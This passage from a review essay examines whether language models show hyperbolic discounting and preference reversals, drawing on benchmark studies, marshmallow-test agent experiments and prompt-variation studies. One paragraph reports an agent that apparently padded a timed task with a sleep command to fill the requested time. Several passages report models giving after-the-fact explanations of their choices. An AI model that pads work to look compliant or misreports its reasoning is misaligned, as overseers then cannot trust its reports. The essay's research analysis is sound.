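The same study asked twelve models sixteen questions, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. Belief questions, such as the chance of tails after a coin has landed heads, have a correct answer, and larger models got more of them right. On preference questions, large models were 33 percentage points less likely than smaller ones of the same generation to give the answer the researchers classed as rational. They were also 22 points more likely to answer as most people do, but this difference was not statistically significant. Newer models differed from older ones in the same two ways, and both differences were significant.

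These results are weak evidence about choices over time, because only one of the six preference questions involves a delay. The rest are about gambles and a shopping trip. With so few questions, one or two unusual ones could also produce much of the trend. The classification by size is rough too. The researchers treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4 but list no parameter count for it.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that larger models answer preference questions more like people partly because their training relies more on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. They did not test this, and all twelve models had some of this training, including GPT-4, which never showed a reversal. A direct test would compare the same model before and after the training.

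Telling the models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility made little difference. It raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by about 4 percentage points, averaged over all twelve models. Expected utility is a theory of choice under risk and doesn't cover discounting, so the instruction was rather indirect for the question about delay.

### A thousand management decisions

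*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested for reversals in many situations instead of one. Its benchmark covers 30 biases, with 1,000 tests for each. The tests come from 200 management scenarios, such as deciding whether to proceed to the next phase of a clinical trial, and GPT-4o filled in the details. For hyperbolic discounting, one version of each test offers a smaller reward immediately or a larger one later, and the other moves both rewards to a distant date.

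The design avoids two weaknesses of the single textbook prompt. The researchers sent each version to the model in a separate call, so the model couldn't compare them, and reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests. They also let the model reason freely before choosing and set the temperature to zero.

The model answers on a seven-point scale, and the score measures how far its answer moves between the two versions. In its usual form, the score is

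(a₁ − a₂)/max(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the two answers and the sign allows for the order of the options. Scores can be positive or negative, and zero means no shift on average.

Such a score can be above zero even when the model's preference doesn't reverse. Suppose this item uses the usual form, and the scale runs from a strong preference for one reward to a strong preference for the other. A model that moves from 3 to 2 then scores 0.33, although it favors the same reward both times. A model that moves across the whole scale, from 7 to 1, scores 0.86. An average of 0.25 could therefore come from complete reversals in under a third of the tests, or from a small shift in every test.

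The average score was 0.24, and GPT-4o scored 0.22. Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, scored 0.80. This is close to the highest score the formula allows, so the model must have reversed strongly in most tests. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.00, but this doesn't show that it was consistent, because a baseline that picked at random also averaged zero. Llama also failed to choose any option in a third of the tests across the whole benchmark.

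The benchmark also allows a check on whether larger models reverse more, this time using only questions about delay.

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 (mini) | 0.22 (full size) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.11 (8B) | 0.38 (405B) |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.00 (1B) | 0.14 (3B) |
| Mistral | 0.23 (Small) | 0.22 (Large) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.29 (Flash) | 0.15 (Pro) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.35 (9B) | 0.18 (27B) |
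| WizardLM-2 | 0.26 (7B) | 0.02 (8x22B) |

The larger model scored higher in three families and lower in three, with almost no difference in the seventh. Although larger models are generally more human-like on preference questions, reversals did not consistently increase with model size here.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was tested in both studies. It reversed in all 100 runs on the textbook pair but scored only 0.15 on the benchmark. The two tests used different amounts, delays and formats. The benchmark let the model reason before answering and didn't show it the other version of the question. The familiar wording of the textbook pair may also have mattered. Neither study can separate these causes, but the gap is a good reason not to generalize from the textbook result.

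### From a fitted curve to a reversal

Several large studies of newer models always made the sooner reward immediate. Fish and colleagues, whose newest model dates from November 2025, offered the $100 "right now" in every question. Tak and colleagues had a prompt template that could delay the sooner reward, but they always set that delay to zero. Mazeika and colleagues compared $1,000 now with different later amounts. Ross and colleagues, who tested earlier models, varied the immediate amount and compared it with a delayed payment. None of these data can show a reversal, because the researchers never offered the same pair of rewards with both moved further into the future.

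A fitted curve does predict reversals, though. Take k = 0.0016 per day, the questionnaire score that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found for Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude. Offered $1,000 now or $1,200 in 180 days, a hyperbolic discounter with that k takes the $1,000, because the $1,200 is worth only 1,200/1.288 = $932. The formula for the switching point gives

t* = 180 × 1,000/200 − 1/0.0016 = 900 − 625 = 275 days.

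If both rewards move more than 275 days further away, the discounter should prefer to wait for the $1,200.

The studies that fitted hyperbolas to language models' choices don't appear to have checked this kind of prediction. The nearest precedent is an experiment by Glautier and colleagues, in which people mostly did not reverse their preferences where their earlier answers predicted they would.

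Testing for reversals is worthwhile because other ways of choosing fit the questionnaire score equally well. The model might apply the hyperbola to the time between the two rewards instead of to the delay from today. It would then compare SS with LL/(1 + kD), where D is the time between the rewards, however far away both are. On the questionnaire the smaller reward is always immediate, so this time equals the larger reward's delay from today, and the two rules give identical answers to every question. The model might also follow the earlier rule of waiting for any bonus above 15%, however long the delay.

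| Rule | $1,000 now or $1,200 in 180 days | The same pair, a year further away |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola measured from today | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Hyperbola applied to the gap | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Wait for any bonus above 15% | $1,200 | $1,200 |

Only the first rule produces a reversal, so even a perfect fit to choices between now and later can't show that a model's preferences are inconsistent over time.

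The figure of 275 days is also imprecise, because a score of 0.0016 only places k between 0.001 and 0.0025. If k is 0.0025, the switch comes at 500 days. If k is 0.001, the discounter never switches, because it waits for the $1,200 even when the $1,000 is immediate. Lowering the later amount to $1,150 makes a better test, because the switch then comes between 200 and 800 days for every k in the range. A model that follows the hyperbola should therefore take the $1,000 when it is immediate, but wait for the $1,150 when both rewards are three years further away.

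GPT-4o can be tested in a similar way at a shorter delay. Its choices in Fish and colleagues' experiment roughly fit an interest rate of 5.5% a year plus a flat charge of 60 cents for waiting. A model with those preferences would take $100 now over $100.80 in a month, because the extra 80 cents is less than the 46 cents in interest plus the 60-cent charge. Adding a month to both dates would test what the charge applies to. If it applies to any payment that isn't immediate, it applies to both options and cancels out, so the model would choose the $100.80. If it applies to choosing the later of two payments, the model would still take the $100. The existing data fit both versions.

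### When the calculation is hard

People may produce hyperbolic curves partly because the questions are difficult. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by removing the delays. For example, they turned a choice involving $50 in 12 months into a "mirror" version in which the participant received the money immediately, but reduced by 4% twelve times in a row. The mirror version involves no waiting, so impatience can't affect the answer. Anyone who does the calculation correctly will discount exponentially, at 4% a step.

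Participants' errors looked hyperbolic. They undervalued money that shrank only a few times and overvalued money that shrank many times. In ordinary questions about delayed payments, their implied yearly discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points with each extra year of delay. In the mirrors, it fell by 4.8 points with every twelve extra steps, or 86% as much.

Other results from the study support the same conclusion. When participants were certain of their answers and gave the same answers when asked again, the decline was only about a tenth as large as in their other decisions. Making the questions harder, for instance by writing $40 as (4 × 8/2) + (8 × 9/2) − 12, made the choices more hyperbolic. *Rational hyperbolic discounting* (2019) also derives a hyperbolic shape without assuming any weakness for immediate rewards. It attributes the shape to the payments being small compared with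 a person's wealth and to people judging future payments inaccurately.

But difficulty did not produce reversals. The researchers fitted the beta-delta model to the mirrors and got a β of 0.85, low enough to predict a reversal on $100 and $110. They also tested for reversals directly by adding the same number of shrinking steps to both options, the mirror equivalent of a front-end delay. This raised participants' implied discount rate by 3.8 points, the opposite of what the fitted β predicts. With delayed payments, a front-end delay of four or six months lowered the rate by 4.2 points, as present bias predicts.

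This is probably because a front-end delay leaves the time between the two rewards unchanged. Someone who misjudges what a six-month gap is worth will misjudge it in both questions, so the error cancels out. Enke and colleagues therefore recommend using front-end delays to measure present bias and advise against inferring it from the shape of the curve. The remaining reversal effect in their data was small, and a shift of four points in a yearly rate changes the choice only for people already close to indifferent.

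A tester could give the same mirrors to a language model, and newer models would probably do well on them. When Fish and colleagues specified an interest rate, the models chose correctly at least 94% of the time, even though the researchers picked amounts close to the cutoff. Difficulty is therefore a weaker explanation for these models than for people, provided the models also do the calculation without being given a rate.

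### When the payment is uncertain

Doubts about payment can produce a real switch in the paired test. Suppose a model assumes that any delayed payment has a 10% chance of never arriving, however long the delay. The $110 tomorrow is then worth $99, so the model takes the $100 today. When both rewards are pushed back 30 days, they carry the same risk, and the model waits for the $110. Its choices match those of a beta-delta agent with β = 0.9, but they result from the assumed risk of nonpayment, and the model may not be impatient at all.

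If the risk of default instead builds up over time at a known, constant daily rate, discounting is exponential and the model never switches. If the daily rate is constant but unknown, Sozou's result from earlier allows an exact hyperbola, with k equal to the average daily risk. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019) notes that researchers have tried several times to defend exponential discounting against evidence of this sort because of its theoretical appeal.

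Unknown risk seems unlikely to explain the textbook results. A hyperbolic discounter reverses on $100 and $110 only if k is above 0.1, so this explanation requires an expected daily risk of more than 10%. At k = 0.0016 the assumption is less extreme, but it still implies a 37% chance that money due in a year never comes.

An impatient agent takes the $100 when day 30 arrives, while a distrustful one may wait as planned. To tell impatience from distrust, the tester can state in the prompt that both payments are certain. Enke and colleagues told participants to assume this when answering questions about delayed payments, and still found the small effect of the front-end delay. Doubts about payment therefore don't seem to explain the whole effect, at least in people, though some participants may have ignored the instruction.

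### Questions the model may have seen before

Language models pose another problem because the textbook pair is probably in their training text. Frederick and colleagues used it in 2002 in one of the best-known reviews of the field, and discussions of the example usually give the typical human answer beside the question. A model can learn from such text that people take the $100 today and wait for the $110 in 31 days, then repeat that answer without weighing money against time. Bini and colleagues updated the travel time in their shopping question but left the amounts and dates in this one unchanged. They also presented the two scenarios together, much as a textbook would.

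Mazyaki and colleagues reproduce an exchange that shows a model can recognize this kind of test. The model had chosen between 20 cents in four weeks and a series of smaller, sooner amounts. When asked how it knew its answer, it described the questions as "a classic experiment in economics and psychology" for measuring discount rates and mentioned Laibson's research. According to the reply, it had estimated a common human discount rate, then worked out a plausible switching point. A model may invent an explanation for an earlier answer after the fact, so the reply doesn't prove that the model chose this way. But the amounts were not well known, which suggests that new numbers alone won't prevent recognition.

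Familiarity with the literature might also explain why larger models answer belief questions more accurately but preference questions more like humans do. Published discussions of probability puzzles normally give the correct answer, while discussions of preference questions mostly report what people choose. A model that had learned this material thoroughly would show both trends.

Another result from Bini and colleagues fits this idea. For three questions about gambles, they added a summary of known human errors to the rational-investor prompt and told the models to avoid those errors. Rational answers fell by 29 points and human-like answers rose by 20. The researchers blame information overload, but the summary may also have cued human-like answers by describing how people answer.

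The fitted curves give another reason for suspicion. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro would each need a k above 0.1 to reverse on the textbook pair, more than sixty times the 0.0016 that the questionnaire gave for Claude and Gemini in 2026. The models may have changed between versions. They may also apply a flat penalty to any delayed payment, and one of about 13% would produce both results. Or they may have memorized the textbook answer, which the published data don't rule out.

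A tester can look for memorized answers by asking about delays that the textbooks skip. A hyperbolic discounter has a definite switching point, and the formula says how it should move when the amounts change. Suppose a model starts waiting for the $110 once the $100 is more than five days away, which implies k = 0.2. With $105 in place of the $110, its switching point should be

t* = 1 × 100/5 − 1/0.2 = 15 days.

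There is no reason to expect a language model that is repeating its training data about the textbook pair to shift its switching point by exactly that amount. The beta-delta model instead predicts that any switch will come as soon as neither reward is immediate.

### No time passes between the questions

In all of these tests, the model answers both questions at effectively the same moment, so it cannot break a plan. In Halevy's terms, the paired test measures stationarity but not time consistency.

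For a model without memory, the difference hardly matters, because it gets the same prompt on day 30 as on day 0. If it reverses in the paired test, it will also take the $100 on day 30, despite having said on day 0 that it would wait.

A model working as an agent, though, may have its own plan and a record of twenty-nine days of waiting in its prompt. It might stick to the plan because the plan is in the prompt, or it might take the money anyway.

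## Testing language model agents that must wait step by step

Making an agent choose again at every step of a wait tests whether it keeps to a plan. Researchers have done this with versions of the marshmallow test, in which Stanford psychologists offered young children one treat now or two if they waited. The results show when language model agents give in, but the usual form of the task can't show a preference reversal, because the smaller reward is available immediately from the start.

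### One question about a child

An early test of waiting in language models involved only one choice. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues had GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) play Janice, a child who could have one candy now or two later. They collected ten answers for each combination of age and delay.

| Janice's age | Waits two hours | Waits 15 minutes |
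|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers then changed some details to check whether GPT-4 was just repeating the Stanford results. Playing a five-year-old, GPT-4 chose one candy now over two bitter melons in two hours, and over two candies in two years. Both answers seem sensible, but it also chose to wait two months for one extra candy.

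The same paper shows why one answer isn't enough. GPT-4 played a student who must write a report on one of the next four days and miss that day's film, with the films getting better each day. GPT-4 named only one day, generally a later one for students with lower grades. Suppose missing the films costs 1, 2, 4 and 7, and the student has β = 0.4 and δ = 1, the values Coletta and colleagues use in their analysis. On day 1, writing now costs 1 and writing tomorrow feels like 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the student plans to write on day 2. A sophisticated student does so, because they foresee that if they delayed again, they would keep delaying until day 4. A naive student delays again on day 2 (writing now costs 2, and waiting a day feels like 0.4 × 4 = 1.6) and on day 3 (4 against 0.4 × 7 = 2.8), and so misses the best film.

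Both students would answer "day 2" if asked on day 1, so a model that answers "day 3" or "day 4" is probably predicting what a weak student ends up doing.

### Twenty chances to give in

Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2025), at Carleton University, turned the single choice into a sequence of choices in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*. The agent can eat its marshmallow at any time, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, or wait 20 simulated minutes for a reward of 2. At each step, the prompt states how many minutes have passed. The agent then writes out its thoughts, may ask itself a few questions, and answers either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow".

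All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. The researchers varied the persona's age (child, adult, senior or none) and its desire for sweets (craving, liking, neutral or none). They also varied whether agents could see what others had done and whether the self-questioning was required. This gave 64 combinations with 300 runs each, or 19,200 in total.

They analyzed the runs with two tools from medical statistics. A survival curve gives the share of agents still waiting after each step. The hazard at a step is the chance that an agent still waiting gives in at that step. If 12 of 100 agents give in at the first step and 1 of the remaining 88 gives in at the second, the survival curve falls to 88% and then 87%, while the hazard falls from 12% to about 1%.

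In the experiment, 12.5% of agents took the marshmallow at once and 24.1% took it at some point. After the first decision, agents that were still waiting took it at an average rate of less than 1% per step.

This drop can happen even if no individual agent becomes more patient. Suppose half the agents have a constant hazard of 30% and the other half 1%. The overall hazard is 15.5% at the first step but only 5.4% at the sixth, because most of the impatient agents have left. The Carleton runs mixed children who crave sweets with adults who are neutral about them, so this probably explains some of the drop.

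The personas had by far the largest effects. A child persona raised the odds of giving in at a given step (the chance of eating divided by the chance of waiting) about 66-fold compared with an adult one. For example, if an adult persona had a 0.1% chance of giving in at each step, a child persona would have about a 6% chance. Over 19 steps, the chance of giving in at some point would be about 2% for the adult persona and 70% for the child persona.

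Requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds of giving in by 42%. The researchers had expected more deliberation to help, and they suggest that it draws attention to the temptation at the first decision. The effect on final outcomes was modest, with 74.1% of agents waiting to the end when they had to question themselves and 77.6% when they didn't. When the researchers removed both age and craving from the prompt, almost all agents waited.

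### Eight models and their stated reasons

The same three researchers extended the task to more models. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran it 84,540 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek 3.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026. The paper reports that 6.2% of all agents gave in at once and 17.6% gave in at some point. (The 17.6% seems to be an average over experimental conditions, since the total of 14,025 runs is 16.6%.)

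The table shows how many times higher the odds of giving in at a step were under the first condition than under the second.

| Comparison | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | All eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Child or adult persona | 66.3 | 8.65 |
| Senior or adult persona | 7.55 | 5.60 |
| Craving sweets or neutral | about 33 | 3.8 |
| Self-questioning compulsory or optional | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| Seeing other agents or not | 1.28 | 1.01 |

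Seeing other agents raised the odds by 28% in the Gemini study but made no detectable difference across the eight models. Even for Gemini, it lowered the share that waited to the end only from 76.3% to 75.4%.

The two columns probably share some of the same Gemini data. The eight-model paper analyzes 4,545 cases in which Gemini gave in, close to the roughly 4,620 in the Gemini study, and both papers report exactly 15 invalid runs. If the data are shared, the agreement about personas is weaker confirmation than it looks.

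Bogdanov and colleagues also studied the reasons agents gave for giving in. They had Gemini 3 Flash sort each agent's last written thoughts into seven categories, then checked 200 of the labels themselves and found good agreement. Among agents that gave in during steps 0 to 5, 42.6% cited craving. Among those that gave in during steps 14 to 19, 16.0% cited craving, 42.4% weighed costs against benefits, and 19.7% cited fatigue or boredom. Child personas mostly cited craving, and senior personas mostly weighed costs and benefits.

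The models also differed in when they gave in. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku rarely gave in at any step. Gemini's risk of giving in was concentrated in the first few minutes. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the risk was high at first, then rose again between steps 14 and 19.

### Why discounting can't explain late surrender

It would be natural to read a late surrender as a preference reversal, since the agent has waited for the larger reward and then takes the smaller one. But in this task the smaller reward is immediate at every step, and the larger one only gets closer. Let d(m) be the weight on a reward m steps away, with d(0) = 1 and d falling as m grows. With m steps left:

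The agent waits if 2d(m) > 1.

One step later, 2d(m − 1) > 2d(m) > 1, so it waits again, and so on to the end.

Planning to eat at a later step never helps, because a reward of 1 is worth less later than now. The result therefore holds for naive, sophisticated and committed agents under exponential, hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting.

Thus, only an agent's first decision gives information about its discounting. When the reward of 2 is twenty steps away, a hyperbolic agent waits if k is below 0.05 per step and eats at once if k is higher. An exponential agent waits if δ is above 0.966 and eats at once if δ is lower.

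Bogdanov and colleagues report one run in which GPT-4o mini, playing an adult with a neutral attitude to sweets, ate the marshmallow at step 17. Under the hyperbolic formula, refusing to wait three more steps requires a k above 1/3, but the agent's earlier choice to wait required a k below 1/20. Among agents that gave in, nearly half in the Gemini study and about two thirds in the eight-model study did so after the first decision. A fixed discount function alone cannot produce these later surrenders.

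Noise could explain roughly how many runs end early, but it can't explain why the hazard rises late in Llama and Devstral. If an agent ate the marshmallow by mistake 1% of the time at each step, about 17% of runs would end early over 19 steps, nearly as many as in the eight-model study. Mistakes at a fixed rate would keep the hazard constant. If mistakes are less likely when one option is clearly better, the hazard should fall, because waiting becomes more attractive as the end approaches. For an agent with k = 0.03, waiting is worth 1.25 at the start, 1.54 with ten steps left and 1.94 with one step left.

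Doubt about the rules is another possible explanation. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, three- and four-year-olds waited an average of 734 seconds out of a possible 900. After seeing adults break commitments, they waited only 535 or 394 seconds, depending on how the broken commitments had turned out. An agent might similarly doubt that the second marshmallow will come, but a constant doubt only multiplies 2d(m) by a fixed probability, so the proof still holds unless the doubt grows during the wait. Confusion about the rules did appear mainly in late surrenders, though it accounted for only 1.6% of the total.

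Fatigue has a similar problem as an explanation. If each step of waiting is equally tiring, an agent with fewer steps left has less fatigue ahead of it, which is another reason to continue. Giving up near the end could be worthwhile only if each step were more tiring than the last, and nothing in the task makes it so.

A model might still write as a tired person would. Bogdanov and colleagues think the change from craving to fatigue most likely comes from learned patterns in how people describe self-control, and they don't claim that the models run out of anything. They add that a long wait also gives an agent more waiting to complain about. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) offers indirect support, since its tests found that language models reproduce human illusions about how long something feels, and do so more strongly than people. A model that writes as though a wait feels long could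 easily write itself into giving up. (Changing the persona is one way to test for this kind of imitation.)

### A task that could show a reversal

A task can reveal a reversal only if both rewards are in the future when it starts. At step 0, the agent chooses between a reward of 1 at step 10 and a reward of 2 at step 12. At step 10, the tester lets the agent choose again, now between 1 immediately and 2 in two steps. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per step initially values the options at 1/11 ≈ 0.09 and 2/13 ≈ 0.15, so it chooses the 2. At step 10, it values them at 1 and 2/3, so it switches to the 1.

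The tester should let the agent choose again in only a random half of the runs and hold it to its first choice in the rest, so that the first choice has consequences.

In another arm, the agent can sign a binding contract at step 0 that removes the choice at step 10 and gives a reward of 1.5 at step 12 instead of 2. The reward is reduced because an agent that expects to wait anyway would lose nothing by signing a contract that kept the full 2. A sophisticated agent with k = 1 expects to take the reward of 1 at step 10, so it should sign for any reward at step 12 above 13/11, or about 1.18.

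| Agent | Choice at step 0 | Reopened choice at step 10 | Contract paying 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 2 | Waits for the 2 | Refuses |
| Naive hyperbolic, k = 1 | 2 | Takes the 1 | Refuses |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic, k = 1 | 2 | Takes the 1 | Signs |
| Committed hyperbolic, k = 1 | 2 | Waits for the 2 | Refuses |

A language model needs two further controls. In one, a fresh agent with no record of earlier steps chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in two steps. If it takes the 1 while agents that can see their own written plan wait, then seeing the plan is what makes those agents wait for the larger reward.

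In the other control, the agent goes through the same ten steps but then chooses between a reward of 1 at step 20 and a reward of 2 at step 22. A hyperbolic agent still chooses the 2. An agent that has come to describe itself as tired, or that tends to change its answer when asked again, may choose the 1 here too. The tester can attribute a switch to the reward being immediate only if switches are more common when the 1 is available immediately than in this control.

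The reward amounts also have to suit the agent's patience. With rewards of 1 and 2, a hyperbolic agent reverses only if k is above 0.5, and a beta-delta agent with δ close to 1 reverses only if β is below about 0.5. Nearly all the Carleton agents without a persona waited twenty steps for a reward twice as large, which implies a k below 0.05 under the hyperbolic formula, so they would not reverse in this test whatever the shape of their discount curve.

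For an agent with k = 0.04, a reversal requires a bonus between 5.7% and 8%. Rewards of 100 and 107, for example, are worth 71.4 and 72.3 at step 0, so the agent plans to wait. At step 10 the 107 is worth 99.1, so the agent takes the 100. Since the tester won't know k in advance, the test should include a range of small bonuses.

### Steps and minutes

All of these delays are measured in steps, and the prompt gives the agent its place in the sequence. A test that required waiting in real time would also depend on the agent's ability to track elapsed time, which is often poor.

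In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.1 agents had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer. When the agents knew only the total time, they reached a deal in 4% of negotiations. Showing them the time left at each turn raised this to 32%. When the limit was five to nine turns instead, they reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations, so they could negotiate to a deadline when they could count it in turns.

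Newer agents estimate elapsed time well when their transcripts contain time cues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents how long they had spent on tasks they had just finished. With timestamps, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07. Without timestamps or other time cues, it was typically off by a factor of 5.4, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by about 2.6. Earlier models had the same weakness. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that GPT-4o, given no timing information, estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8 seconds.

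An agent that can see the time may still fail to act on it. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025), models saw timestamped conversations and had to decide whether earlier information was too old to rely on. None scored above 65% for agreement with human judgments, where guessing scores 50%. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) describes a board game in which Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, kept rechecking coordinates, and answered after 12.5 seconds.

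These errors would distort a discount rate measured in minutes. If an agent thinks every wait is 2.6 times its actual length, a hyperbola fitted to its choices gives a k 2.6 times too high. A missing clock could also hide a reversal, because an agent that hasn't noticed that the smaller reward is due will keep treating both rewards as distant. The tester should therefore state the current time and both payment times at every choice.

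Stopping early in real time isn't good evidence of impatience either. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told agents to work on tasks for a set period. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. On the longest requests, Fable stopped early 89% of the time, but it received no reward for stopping. It mostly took as long as the task needed. When the researchers asked it to spend 16 times as long on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times as long.

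In 14 of 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, Astra appeared to finish the task and then filled the time by running a command that paused it. In a real-time version of the two-date test, an agent could do the same at step 0 and wake at step 12, after the chance to take the smaller reward had passed. If it did this to avoid the temptation, it would have committed itself to waiting, so a tester should record sleep commands along with the choices.

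## Telling a stable preference from imitation by changing the prompt

A language model that takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow may have a stable preference for earlier rewards, or it may be imitating what an impatient person would say. Researchers try to tell these apart by changing a part of the prompt that should matter under one explanation but not the other, such as the language it is written in or the character the model is asked to play. Many models' answers change with the prompt, often in ways that fit imitation better than a stable preference. But people's answers also change with the wording of a question, so a shift alone is weak evidence of imitation.

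### Five explanations for one answer

The model may have its own time preference, a fairly fixed way of weighing money against delay that it learned in training. It might instead imitate the choices of the average person in its training text, or play whatever character the prompt suggests. It might treat the question as a request for financial advice and compare the bonus with an interest rate. Or it might answer at random or by the position of the options, without weighing them.

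| Explanation | Same question in another language | Persona of an impatient person | Prompt states the user's interest rate | Options swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own time preference | Same answer | May act the part | Same answer | Same answer |
| Average person in the text | Moves toward that language's speakers | Moves toward such people | Little change | Same answer |
| Character suggested by the prompt | May change | Moves toward the character | Depends on the character | Same answer |
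| Financial advice | Same answer | Little change | Follows the rate | Same answer |
| Random or by position | No pattern | No pattern | No pattern | Random, or switches to the other reward |

Stable preference and imitation overlap as explanations. Developers train models to answer as a helpful assistant, which is itself a character. If that character is equally patient in every prompt, it's hard to say how its patience differs from the model's own. The assistant role can also affect the answers. When Mazyaki and colleagues told models to act as an AI agent or assistant, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini made future-oriented choices.

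None of the five explanations concerns the discount factor γ that developers may use when training a language model by reinforcement learning. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training four models on math problems, with γ at 1 or below 1. At γ = 1, the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. Below 1, shorter correct answers get a larger reward. If each word counts as one step and γ is 0.9999, a correct answer of 1,000 words gets a reward of about 0.90, and one of 5,000 words gets about 0.61. On average, the models trained with discounting were as accurate as those trained without it and wrote shorter answers.

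The delay in that calculation is the length of the model's own text, and the reward is a training signal. A model trained with γ = 1 could still choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow every time, because people in its training text make that choice.

### Changing the language

Some economists think grammar affects patience. A German speaker can say the equivalent of "I go to the cinema tomorrow", while English generally requires "will" or "going to". In 2013, Keith Chen reported that speakers of languages like German save more and smoke less, and suggested that this is because the future seems closer to them.

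Goli and Singh looked for this pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten of their 22 languages, including German, Mandarin and Japanese, don't require speakers to mark the future. Both models were more patient in these ten. For GPT-4, the 95% interval for the yearly discount rate was 171.5% to 194.8% in the ten languages and 194.8% to 221.0% in the other twelve. When GPT-4 reasoned before choosing, the intervals fell to 120.6% to 136.7% and 130.1% to 147.0%, which overlap.

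The effect of grammar is small compared with the others in the same data. At the midpoints of these intervals, GPT-4 would need about $283 in a year to give up $100 now in the first group of languages, and about $308 in the second. Asking it to reason first lowered these amounts to $229 and $239, so reasoning changed the answers more than grammar did. Individual languages also differed from each other far more than the two groups did. GPT-4 took the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian, and the ranking of languages changed with the model and the method.

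Most of these questions used the made-up currency. Goli and Singh also tried Danish kroner in Danish and US dollars in English, and got discount rates of 128.7% and 118.8%. The grammar theory predicts more patience in Danish, so this result doesn't support it, though the gap is within the margin of error.

The evidence that grammar affects people's patience is also mixed. *Endogenous language use and patience* (Keller, Kiss and Szakál, 2024) studied Hungarian speakers, who can use either the present or the future tense for future events. Nearly 3,500 students chose between 10,000 forints now and a larger amount in two weeks, then completed sentences about the future. The study found no consistent link between the students' patience and the tense they used.

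Keller and colleagues also review earlier experiments. Two laboratory studies changed only the tense of the instructions and found no effect. Two survey experiments assigned bilingual people to one of their two languages and found more future-oriented answers in the languages that don't require a future tense. In a bilingual city, German-speaking children were also more willing to wait than Italian-speaking ones. Something other than tense, such as culture, may vary with language and affect patience, which could reconcile these results.

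If tense does little by itself, GPT-4's pattern probably comes from what speakers of each language write about money and waiting. The reasons GPT-4 gave also varied by language, and Goli and Singh suggest a similar explanation for them. This favors imitation over a single built-in preference. However, the survey experiments found that bilingual people's answers also shift with language, and nobody concludes from this that they have no time preference. Translation may also have contributed, since GPT translated the prompts and may have changed more than the grammar.

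### Telling the model to be patient

Mazyaki and colleagues instructed twelve models more directly, telling each to be "future-oriented" in one condition and "present-oriented" in another. They then asked each model to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and a series of decreasing amounts in one week. They used the amount at which the model switched to calculate the weight it gave the later payment. The weight could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible shift between conditions was 0.33.

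Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. The answer format may partly explain this. The model had to return only the number of the question at which it first switched to the later payment, so a higher number meant less patience. A model that took a higher number to mean more patience would shift in the wrong direction.

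Following the instruction isn't evidence against an underlying preference, because a patient person can also answer impatiently on request. A constant answer isn't good evidence for a preference either. Grok-3 and Gemma gave identical answers in all trials, which might reflect a firm preference or just a habit of returning the same number. A tester could tell which by starting the series at 22 cents instead of 20. A model that switches at 19 cents would then answer "4" instead of "2", while a model that returns the same number out of habit would still answer "2".

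The effects of assigned roles were consistent with imitation or advice. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini became more patient when told to be a finance minister and less patient when told that they were living through a disaster. None of the twelve models responded to being told that they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe. The test could hardly have detected an effect of inflation, because prices that rise by 40% a year rise by only about 2% in three weeks, and the amounts in the series were at least 5% apart. The lack of response is therefore weak evidence that the models failed to imitate local people or to consider local inflation.

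The models' own explanations don't settle the question either. As described earlier, DeepSeek said it had estimated a typical human answer. When asked the same question again, it gave 5 instead of 7 and said both were plausible for a person. These answers reflect quite different levels of patience, since the first implies a bonus of about 25% for waiting three weeks and the second about 43%.

Gemini first attributed its choice to "a personal valuation of a 33% return over three weeks". When asked how it knew this, it said it had no preferences and had constructed a typical human response. Grok justified its choice with a discount rate. Together, these explanations would support three of the five accounts, and Gemini's alone would support two.

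### Playing a heroin user

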